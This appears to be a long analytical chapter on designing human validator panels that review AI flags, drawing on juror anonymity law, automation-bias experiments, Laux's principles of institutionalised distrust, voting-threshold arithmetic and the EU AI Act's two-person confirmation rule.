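American courts have been more selective. The first fully anonymous jury in the country sat in 1977, at the trial of Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, who ran Harlem's largest heroin network, according to Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*. A potential witness was reportedly murdered on the eve of the trial. The judge withheld the jurors' names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds, but Barnes and a co-defendant still clumsily tried to bribe a juror who was an acquaintance of theirs. Validators who vote remotely avoid the risk of being recognized in a courtroom.

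Juror anonymity has since taken many forms. Mangat sorts them by how much information the court withholds, from whom, for how long, and what it eventually releases. One court kept jurors' names, addresses and workplaces from both the defendant and the public, and had federal marshals escort the jurors from a separate meeting place. Another gave the names to the defendant's lawyer but forbade the lawyer to pass them on. A third released the names to the public seven days after the verdict. An organisation that promises its validators "anonymity" should say which form it means.

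Most federal appeals courts allow an anonymous jury if there is strong reason to think the jury needs protection and the judge takes reasonable steps to limit any harm to the defendant. Judges consider links to organised crime, past attempts to interfere with a trial, the likely sentence and the amount of publicity. Mangat objects that a judge who decides before the trial that a defendant belongs to organised crime has come close to prejudging the case. The likely sentence is also a poor guide, since many federal crimes carry long sentences.

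Jurors may draw conclusions from a judge's decision to keep them anonymous. Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, dismissed the worry that anonymity undermines the presumption of innocence, arguing that it rested on doubtful assumptions about how jurors think. In 1998, the psychologists Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham tested the question with mock juries in *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts*. Some jurors were anonymous and others were not. The researchers told some of the anonymous jurors that the purpose was to prevent harassment by outsiders, and others that it was to keep jurors safe.

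Mangat reports that anonymous jurors returned about 15% more guilty verdicts, and that the explanation they received for their anonymity made no significant difference. Judges often tell anonymous jurors that the secrecy is meant to keep the media away, hoping they won't suspect the defendant, but given this result, that explanation may not help.

This is one experiment, and no real defendant's liberty depended on it. The size of the effect is also unclear, because "15% more" could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If named jurors convicted 40% of the time, anonymous jurors could have convicted 46% or 55% of the time. A higher conviction rate also doesn't show that anonymous jurors were wrong more often. Frightened jurors may acquit guilty people, and King argued in *Nameless Justice* (1996) that relieving their fear would make verdicts fairer. But mock jurors have little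 reason to fear a made-up defendant, so relief from fear probably doesn't explain much of the difference. They may have taken the secrecy as a sign that the defendant was dangerous, or felt less responsible for the result.

Even a small shift would matter for a panel reviewing AI flags. Suppose, in the running example of 1,000 flags, anonymity led each validator to uphold 15% of unfounded flags instead of 10%, and 93% of well-founded ones instead of 90%. Two-of-three voting would then produce about 43 wrongful upholds instead of 20, and about 4 wrongful dismissals instead of 8. That might be a good trade-off for scans that may show a tumour, but it looks much worse if the organisation bans people based on the panel's decision.

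King wanted courts to consider making anonymity routine in criminal cases, at least in cities. One of King's arguments is that routine anonymity does not suggest guilt, because if every jury is anonymous, jurors can't infer anything about the defendant from their own anonymity. The argument applies well to AI flags. An organisation that keeps every panel anonymous never has to decide which users are dangerous enough to justify it. If anonymity weakens validators' sense of responsibility, however, making it routine won't help, and the organisation will need another way to hold them to account.

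### Challenging an unnamed validator

Phoenix New Times' *Identity Crisis* reports that Bob Briney, head of the legal defender's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, objected to the idea of making all juries there anonymous, saying that jurors who may sentence someone to death should not "hide behind a number". Jerry Landau, a veteran prosecutor, also wanted openness unless somebody could prove a compelling need for secrecy.

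A more practical objection to anonymity is that people can't point out a judge's hostility towards them if they don't know who the judge is. Before an American trial, lawyers question possible jurors and try to remove the biased ones. They can now buy software that searches jurors' social media accounts for signs of their views, but Mangat notes that it is useless when the jury is anonymous. After the trial, people outside the court can't investigate a juror whose name they don't know.

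A third party can screen out some biased validators by comparing their employers, addresses and past disputes with those of the person judged, and removing anyone with a link. This would easily catch a shared employer but would rarely catch a grudge from school, because often only the two people involved know about it. The person judged should therefore be able to give the third party a short list of people he considers biased against him, with reasons, and the third party could exclude them from the draw. It must not tell him whether anyone on the list was in the pool, because he could use that information to find out who the validators are.

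Published reasons also help, because anyone can check an argument without knowing who wrote it. If a panel upholds a flag on the Pakistani speech because "the post calls for killing officials", a reader can watch the video and see what the panel missed. Mangat would require anonymous juries to give reasons for their verdicts. A biased validator can still find a respectable argument for the result she wanted, and reasons reveal her bias only if she argues badly or keeps using the same odd argument against the same kind of person. A turn of phrase or a piece of local knowledge can also identify the author, so somebody should edit the reasons before publication.

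A long voting record may reveal bias that no single decision shows, and an auditor can examine it without knowing the validator's name. For example, validator 4471 might have upheld 30 of 40 flags on posts by supporters of one party and 12 of 40 on posts by supporters of its rival. If the two sets of posts were equally bad, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The auditor should then compare 4471's votes with those of other validators on the same posts, because one party's supporters may really have broken the rules more often.

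A pseudonym isn't enough when there is evidence of a bribe, because an investigator needs the validator's name to find their bank account. An independent body should therefore keep a register that links pseudonyms to people, and open it to a court or an auditor under conditions fixed in advance. Peru's code number shows what can happen when nobody can or will make the link. But anyone who obtained the register could use it to target validators, and Facebook's bug shows how such information can leak. Keeping the names and the votes with separate bodies would reduce the damage, since a thief would have to break into both to learn how anyone voted.

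Together these measures meet most of the practical objection, at least where the penalty is the loss of a post or an account. They don't meet Briney's objection, because the person judged still never learns who decided against him, and they don't help the public understand a decision afterwards. In 2000 one anonymous jury convicted Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana, of corruption, and a second acquitted him of other charges. A newspaper editor who wanted to ask the jurors why told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that "History loses." The court had been more worried about harassment of those jurors than about their safety, because reporters had followed and contacted jurors in a related trial despite an order keeping them anonymous. If harassment is the only danger, it may be enough to withhold the names for some weeks or months.

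### Laux's institutionalised distrust

All these protections rest on the assumption that validators, and the people who manage them, may be weak, lazy or corrupt. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who leads a project on human oversight of AI at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), thinks designers should make that assumption openly. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can reasonably trust a government because elections and courts exist in case it misbehaves.

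Laux starts from two ways in which people fail at overseeing AI. They may lack the skill, or they may have bad incentives, which include boredom and lack of time as well as money. He also distinguishes "first-degree" overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from "second-degree" overseers, who review it afterwards. Validators who vote before anything happens to the user belong to the first group, and an auditor who checks their votes belongs to the second. Laux then proposes six principles. He wrote them mainly for public bodies, so the right-hand column is an adaptation:

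| Principle | What Laux proposes | What it could mean for a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show by testing that the overseers can do the job | Test validators on cases with known answers |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate auditors so that they do not come to depend on the companies they audit | Change the outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide, in case one has bad motives | Require two votes out of three |
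| Limited competence of institutions | Divide power so that overseers can check one another | Let separate bodies run the pool, hold the names and audit the votes |
| Justiciability and accountability | Give affected people a way to complain or appeal, and consider making overseers liable | Allow appeals, and open the register of names to a court |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how well it performs | Publish the voting rules and error rates |

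Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more than skill. Rotation, for instance, removes auditors just as they have learned the job. Groups can cancel out their members' mistakes but can also amplify them. He applies this to the European Union's draft AI Act, which required at least two people to confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Laux writes that two people guard against one bad motive, but that the law should add a third if the aim is better judgement.

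Laux's argument is theoretical, and he calls for experiments on how incentives affect overseers. It still helps with the apparent conflict between anonymity and openness. He asks for transparency about the procedure, any use of AI in the oversight itself, and test results, all of which an organisation can publish without naming its validators.

His suggestion about liability fits less well with protection from pressure. If a validator can be sued over a wrong vote, she will lean towards whichever mistake is less likely to bring a lawsuit. Someone whose private conversation was wrongly reported to the police may never find out, but a murder victim's family will very likely learn that a warning went unreported. She would therefore be wise to uphold almost every flag. It would be better to make the organisation liable for honest mistakes and keep personal liability for validators who take bribes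 or knowingly vote against the evidence.

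## What validators are shown, and how the AI's flag sways them

The AI's flag can sway a validator even when nobody bribes, threatens or hurries her, because she usually knows about it before she opens the case file.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. People may accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out. When a flag covers only part of a case, a validator may miss the rest. For example, if the AI flagged a post for inciting violence, the validator may not notice that it also gives someone's home address.

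AI suggestions can sway specialists too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but its wrong estimates led experts to abandon correct ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

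Following a machine isn't always a mistake, of course. Psychologists measure how far people follow advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A validator who first puts the chance of a violation at 40%, then sees an AI score of 80% and settles on 60%, has moved halfway, so *w* is 0.5. That weight is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as she is and makes different mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The experts in their own study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their first judgement, though those with more experience relied on it less.

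A panel has another reason for caution, because the flag is what sent it the case. If only 30% of flags are well-founded, as in the running example, a validator should start by assuming a 30% chance that this one is. She will probably start higher if her screen labels the post "incitement, 92%".

### Four ways to present a case

An organisation can show validators more or less of what the AI concluded:

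| What validators see | Help gained | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and score | They know what to look for, and can spend longer on doubtful cases | They all start from the same number |
| Flag without score | They know which rule to check | They still know the AI's answer |
| Flag and the AI's reasons | They notice details that they might have missed | A persuasive wrong argument reaches the whole panel |
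| Evidence alone, with unflagged cases mixed in | Each vote is a fresh judgement, and the panel may find violations that the AI missed | Little, unless the AI selects the evidence |

The most useful comparison of such displays comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked without help, and nine others each saw a different selection of output from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, and unaided workers were right 69.3% of the time.

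Only one display significantly raised workers' accuracy. It showed the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected from them, but not its reasoning or verdict. Workers who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Workers who also saw the AI's reasons and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching about 85%. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. A verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect, but this doesn't prove that the score caused the harm, because the two displays may have had similar effects. Workers relied on the AI too much even though the scores for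 these sentences were never above 62% and the screen warned that the AI could be wrong.

These results count against some common advice. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing doctors confidence levels and explanations so that they evaluate the AI's output instead of passively accepting it. In the legal commentary *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin also wants operators to see when a system is uncertain and which data it relied on. Neither supports its argument with experiments. The kind of explanation seems to matter a good deal. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a house-price experiment in which a standard explanation, showing how much each feature contributed to the AI's estimate, tended to pull people towards that estimate. People who saw no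 explanation stayed closer to their own first answers.

Another option is to show validators two possible answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's preferred answer was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. For a yes-or-no flag, the two answers would have to be more specific than "uphold" and "dismiss". For the post of the Pakistani speech, for example, the screen could show "a call for violence" and "a news report about a politician who used violent language".

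The best display may also change as validators gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The selected evidence no longer helped, and the display with reasons, verdict and score now made people less accurate overall. Lay validators may need more protection from a visible flag than specialists do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, found that when people saw an incorrect AI label, those recruited online made more errors than tutors. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw no AI suggestion.

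Showing validators only the evidence does not remove the AI's influence if the AI picks the evidence. If it highlighted only the line about hanging in the Pakistani speech, all three validators would get the same misleading view. The case file should always include the full original, with any highlights switched off until the validator asks for them.

### Product adverts with and without AI findings

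Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied their company's review of short product adverts made by AI. Other AI systems checked each scene against the product's catalogue photos and flagged mistakes such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. Five staff reviewers saw these findings and had to accept or reject each one. Two reviewers later judged 60 of the same adverts with the findings hidden. They marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, compared with 58% by majority vote among reviewers who saw the findings.

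This was not a randomised experiment, and the two figures are not quite comparable because the 58% is a majority verdict, which on some adverts came from a single person, while the 26% is an average of two individuals. The gap is about as large, at 61% against 29%, among the 39 adverts that had three reviews in the first round.

One reviewer saw all 60 adverts with the AI's findings on screen and, two weeks later, without them. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. Boredom may explain part of the drop, since in the second round the share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20, and the typical review shortened from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But even 25% is far below the 61% the reviewer marked in the same first 20 adverts with the findings.

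Nobody knows how many of the extra marks were correct, because nobody labelled these scenes independently. But the company had people label 120 scenes from other adverts without seeing the AI's output. On those, the product checker caught 26 of 29 defective scenes but also flagged 30 of 91 clean ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates on the 60 adverts, where it flagged 68% of scenes, then about 62% of the scenes were defective. For the true figure to be 26%, the checker would have had to flag about 60% of the clean scenes instead of 33%.

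This rough calculation suggests that many of the extra marks were right and that reviewers working alone missed a lot. But it rests on only 29 defective scenes, and the company had used the same labels to choose the checker's design. Reviewers accepted the AI's flags selectively, agreeing with 75% of its findings about the product but rejecting 153 of its 187 flags for mispronounced words. A reviewer can easily hear whether a word sounds right, but can easily miss a buckle in the wrong colour and then readily accept it as a fault once someone points it out.

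### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court have about four minutes to check each debt case, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant for this review (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It marks each requirement as satisfied or not, explains why, and quotes the passages it relied on.

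After training, 66 law students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student was to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The correct answers came from two-of-three votes among research assistants who had annotated the files independently.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
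| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. The accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from speed, because the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out. The results cover 204 case reviews from each group, about half the total expected from 66 students reviewing 12 cases each. Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

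Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but on the cases that the AI got wrong, those using it tended to do slightly worse than those working alone. The analysis combines problems that the AI missed with problems that it wrongly raised, so it can't show which kind of mistake students were more likely to follow. Their overall decisions suggest that the AI did not make them generally too trusting or too suspicious of the plaintiffs. Of the 18 cases in which the amount requested did not match the complaint, students alone spotted 61% and students with the AI spotted 94%. On minor defects that the plaintiff could fix, students with the AI correctly passed 82% of sound cases, compared with 69% for students alone.

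Verdicts with reasons helped these students but not the fact-checkers. One likely cause is that the legal assistant was right at least 87% of the time on every requirement, while the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences behind the fact-checkers' results. The students could also check a quoted date against the file in seconds. An organisation whose flags are mostly unfounded is closer to the fact-checkers' situation, so it should be more hesitant to show its validators the AI's verdict.

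### Three validators, one flag

Two-of-three voting relies on validators judging independently. When all three see the same persuasive but wrong flag, their judgments are no longer independent, because they have the same reason to make the same mistake.

Suppose that, in the running example, seeing the AI's flag makes each validator uphold 20% of unfounded flags instead of 10%. A panel of three would then uphold 10.4% of them instead of 2.8%, which is slightly more than the 10% upheld by a single validator who never saw the flag. The panel would uphold even more if the flag misled all three validators on the same cases.

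The advert reviewers agreed much more when the AI's findings were on screen. Agreement on whether the product was wrong was 0.61 among reviewers who saw the findings and 0.17 between the two who didn't, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full agreement. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw with findings, 90% of the product problems the AI had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of those it had flagged. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the same findings may have raised agreement. If votes become more unanimous after an organisation starts showing flags, its decisions may not have improved.

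Voting can still improve accuracy when validators all see the same material. Jain and colleagues collected several ratings per sentence from workers who saw the evidence the AI had selected but not its verdict. On the hard sentences, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time, so the workers must have been making different mistakes.

### Voting before seeing the flag

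Asking people to vote before they see the AI's judgment has the best support of the remedies for automation bias. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of a product's reviews swayed people's opinions more when they read it before the customers' reviews than after them. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a similar effect for numerical estimates. People's estimates ended up about half of the way from a suggested number to the true value when they saw the number before the relevant information, and about two-thirds of the way when they saw it afterwards. The reported effect size does not fit the paper's own averages, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Neither experiment involved a flag that people had to uphold or dismiss.

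Voting first does not help much if validators can then freely change their votes. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had all made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and some still abandoned correct ones. But hiding the flag completely would waste whatever the AI noticed that people missed. An organisation can combine the two:

1. The validator reads the full case file and casts a sealed vote.
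2. The software shows her the flag and the passage or part of the image that led to it.
3. She may change her vote only if she names a specific detail that she had missed.
4. The organisation keeps both votes, so that an auditor can see how often flags change people's minds, and whether the changes were right.

If only cases where the validator disagreed with the AI got a second look, almost every change would be towards upholding the flag. The software should therefore also reopen a random sample of cases where they agreed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for checks on medical AI, because the person and the AI may have made the same mistake.

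### Decoys, written reasons and time

Even a validator who votes without seeing the flag can stop paying attention. Htin describes how people get worse at noticing problems when they passively monitor a system that is usually right. In the advert study, one of the two reviewers marked fewer and fewer scenes as the session went on, but the other did not.

An organisation can keep validators alert by mixing decoys, which are cases with known answers, in among the real ones. The most useful decoy here is a harmless post with a convincing but false flag, because anyone who upholds flags without reading will uphold it. If one case in 20 is a decoy, a validator who handles 200 cases a day will meet ten. Telling her promptly when she falls for one reminds her that flags can be wrong. None of the experiments above tested decoys, so their benefit is an inference. The nearest proposal is Htin's recommendation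 that operators practise on examples of the AI failing.

Decoys have to look like real cases, or validators will be careful only when they recognise one. This is a problem with violent or sexual material, because realistic decoys expose validators to more of it for no direct benefit. Decoys also cannot show what the AI is missing, because the organisation already knows their answers. To find that out, it has to mix in real, unflagged cases chosen at random. Adding one for every flagged case would double the panel's work, so a small sample is more realistic.

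Requiring a written reason, not just a click, makes it harder for validators to agree without thinking. The advert reviewers had to accept or reject every finding, and when they accepted one, the software copied the AI's description of the problem into their answer. They left that description unchanged 91% of the time. Validators should write their reasons before they see the AI's, as Htin suggests for judges who use risk scores in sentencing. Otherwise they can paraphrase the flag. One sentence that names the rule and the detail that breaks it would be enough. But even 30 seconds of writing takes up a fifth of the 144 seconds per case available to someone who has to decide 200 cases in a shift.

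More time seems to help people resist a bad suggestion. Under a time limit, the pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they gave the AI more weight and made larger errors. Extra time is less likely to help people find a subtle fault on their own. In advert reviews lasting at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers who were not shown the findings still marked the product wrong in only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority that had seen the findings on the same adverts. An organisation should set the time allowed by the length of the case file, not by the number of cases waiting.

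## Voting thresholds and the errors they produce

The voting threshold determines how validators' votes become a decision. Two votes to uphold a flag and one to dismiss it will uphold the flag under one threshold and dismiss it under another. An organisation therefore chooses which kind of mistake it will make more often when it sets the threshold.

### Five rules for the same 1,000 flags

In the running example, 300 of 1,000 flags are well-founded, and each validator judges 90% of either kind correctly. If validators err independently, five possible rules give these results:

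| Rule for upholding | Well-founded flags upheld | Wrongful dismissals | Wrongful upholds | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 270 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Two of two | 243 | 57 | 7 | 64 |
| Two of three | 292 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Three of three | 219 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Any one of three | 300 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

The binomial formula gives the figures for any panel. If each of *n* validators votes to uphold with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

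*P*(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*.

*C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of *n*. The formula applies twice, with *p* = 0.9 for well-founded flags and *p* = 0.1 for unfounded ones. Under the three-of-three rule, for example, the panel upholds 0.9³ = 72.9% of the 300 well-founded flags and 0.1³ = 0.1% of the 700 unfounded ones.

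Two of three is the only rule in the table that beats a single validator on both kinds of error. Each of the others reduces one kind and increases the other. Moving from two of three to three of three prevents 19 wrongful upholds but adds 73 wrongful dismissals.

A two-of-three panel makes nearly all its wrongful upholds in split votes. It upholds 219 flags unanimously, of which only about one is unfounded, and 92 by two votes to one, of which 19 are unfounded. That is about one in five, the same share as among flags upheld by a single validator, because the opposing votes of two equally accurate validators cancel out and leave only the third vote as evidence.

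An organisation could remove a post on a two-to-one vote but suspend the account only on a unanimous one. However, the penalty would then reveal how the panel voted, which would help anyone checking whether a bribe worked.

The rules also differ in how many reviews they require. Under the two-of-three rule, the third validator needs to vote only if the first two disagree, which happens in 18% of cases, so 1,000 flags take 2,180 reviews instead of 3,000. Under the two-of-two rule, the second validator can skip every flag the first one dismissed, so the same 1,000 flags take 1,340.

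### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each error

Adding the two kinds of wrong decision together makes sense only if they are equally bad, which they rarely are. A calculation that accounts for how bad each kind is starts with the odds that a flag is well-founded before anyone votes, which are 300 to 700. A validator who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to uphold a well-founded flag as an unfounded one. Each vote to uphold therefore multiplies the odds by nine, and each vote to dismiss divides them by nine.

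| Votes to uphold, out of three | Chance that the flag is well-founded | Uphold if a wrongful uphold is less than this many times as bad as a wrongful dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 79% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 312 |

The last column gives the odds that the flag is right after the vote. With two votes to uphold, the flag is 3.9 times as likely to be right as wrong, so upholding it is worthwhile unless wrongly upholding a flag is more than 3.9 times as bad as wrongly dismissing one.

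One example of a harsh consequence is a permanent ban on a small trader whom an AI system accuses of posting fake reviews. The trader may lose a livelihood, while a missed cheat does limited damage. If the organisation considers a wrongful ban ten times as bad as a missed cheat, it should require all three votes for a ban. With a missed cheat counted as one point and a wrongful ban as ten, errors total 88 points per 1,000 flags under that rule, compared with 204 if two votes are enough.

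A second scan is a mild consequence for a patient whose first scan may show a tumour. If missing a tumour is 30 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, one vote out of three should be enough to order the second scan. With an unnecessary scan counted as one point of harm, requiring one vote results in 199 points and requiring two results in 272.

The two errors are harder to weigh when the decision is whether to refer someone to the police. A wrongful referral may send armed officers to an innocent person's home, and a missed one may end in a murder. Nobody can measure how bad one harm is relative to the other, and people will disagree about it. But an organisation that sets a threshold has accepted some range of ratios, even if it has never discussed them. Under the assumptions here, requiring two of three votes makes sense only if a wrongful referral is at least about a twentieth as bad as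 a missed danger and less than 3.9 times as bad.

The range also depends on the base rate. If only 30 of the 1,000 flags were well-founded, a flag with two votes out of three would have a 22% chance of being right. Upholding it would make sense only if a wrongful dismissal were at least 3.6 times as bad as a wrongful uphold. An organisation should therefore reconsider its threshold whenever it changes its AI system.

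An organisation can make a panel stricter without raising the threshold, by telling validators to vote to uphold only when they are very sure. With the same skill but more caution, a validator might uphold 70% of well-founded flags and 2% of unfounded ones. A panel requiring two votes from three such validators would uphold 235 well-founded flags and one unfounded one, slightly better than the 219 and one under three of three. This works only if validators can adjust their standard when asked, which the organisation can check on cases with known answers.

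### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His theorem assumes that a question has a right answer, that an odd number of people vote independently for what they believe, and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, approaching 100%.

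Adding two people to an existing panel shows why. They can change the result only if the panel was divided by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. If each person is right 90% of the time, the newcomers are nine times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. If each is right 40% of the time, they are more likely to overturn a right decision than to correct a wrong one.

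| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

When validators are good, the gains from enlarging the panel soon become small. In the running example, going from two of three to three of five reduces wrong decisions from 28 to about 9 but requires up to 2,000 more reviews. Going to four of seven would require up to another 2,000 reviews and prevent only about six more wrong decisions, leaving about 3.

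Validators who are usually wrong about one kind of flag can still be useful. In a nervous pool, for example, each member might uphold 95% of well-founded flags but also 60% of unfounded ones. A majority of 15 would uphold 79% of the unfounded flags, which is worse than one validator. Requiring 12 votes out of 15 would reduce that to 9%, while still upholding more than 99% of the well-founded flags. A suitable threshold can compensate for bias, but only if validators uphold well-founded flags more often than unfounded ones.

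Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial in *Jury Theorems*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Other theorems, with different assumptions, show that the best group has a limited, possibly small, size, or that even a huge group can be wrong. One reason is that validators who are each right 90% of the time overall may still be wrong about most posts of a particular type, such as those with misleading captions. A bigger panel is more likely to get those posts wrong, and the validators' errors are no longer independent across all flags.

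### Two confirmations under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which Laux discussed in draft, sets a two-of-two rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If one of the two disagrees, the match doesn't count. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

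The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The requirement is not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted that year, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone biometric systems, according to DLA Piper. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

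Requiring both of two reviewers to confirm a match suits a system that searches crowds, because most of its matches may be wrong. If 30 of 1,000 matches are right, a single reviewer who is right 90% of the time confirms 27 of them and 97 wrong ones. Two reviewers who must agree confirm 24 right matches and only 10 wrong ones, but that still means more than a quarter of the matches they confirm are wrong.

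Laux suggested adding a third person if the aim is better judgement, but the effect depends on the threshold. Requiring two of three votes would confirm 27 wrong matches, nearly three times as many as requiring two of two. Requiring all three votes would confirm one wrong match but miss eight of the 30 right matches, compared with six under the two-person rule.

The wording requires two confirmations but doesn't limit how many people an operator may ask. If an operator showed a wrong match to ten reviewers, at least two would confirm it 26% of the time. A court might well reject this practice, but an operator can avoid the problem by fixing the number of reviewers in advance. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers. That person has seen the AI's match from the start and may already believe it. The requirement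 to verify matches "separately" would be stronger if neither reviewer could see the other's answer before giving their own.

### Juries of five, twelve and fifteen

Legislators and judges have long argued about how large a criminal jury should be and what majority it should need for a verdict. Courts rarely find out whether a verdict was right, so jury law is better evidence of how people have reasoned about thresholds than of how many errors each threshold produces.

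In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a criminal jury of five was too small, although it had approved juries of six in 1970. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion cited research suggesting that smaller juries deliberate less well and make more factual mistakes. One of his sources was a 1975 mathematical model by Nagel and Neef of the best jury size and the best fraction needed to convict. They treated a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The weighted total of errors rose when a jury shrank to five or fewer, because more innocent people were convicted.

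The model relied on assumptions about how often jurors are right, and nobody could check those assumptions against real verdicts. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but distrusted the statistics. He conceded that the line between five and six jurors was hard to justify, but said a line had to be drawn somewhere. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected convictions by five votes out of six.

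Five of six is the same fraction as ten of twelve, which the Court had allowed in 1972. The two rules are not equally strict, however. The table shows how often each rule would be met if jurors came at random from a pool in which a given share would vote to convict, and then voted without talking to each other:

| Votes needed | 30% of the pool would convict | 60% would convict | 80% would convict |
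|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 8 of 15 | 5.0% | 78.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 40.3% | 93.9% |
| 5 of 6 | 1.1% | 23.3% | 65.5% |
| 10 of 12 | under 0.1% | 8.3% | 55.8% |
| 6 of 6 | under 0.1% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| 12 of 12 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.9% |

Real jurors discuss the case and often change their minds, so the table's figures are not conviction rates. They do show that the effect of a fractional threshold depends on the size of the panel. When 60% of the pool would convict, a panel of six is nearly three times as likely to reach five votes as a panel of twelve is to reach ten. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, modelled size and threshold together and found that either a large jury that need not be unanimous or a small one that must be can reach accurate verdicts without too many failed trials.

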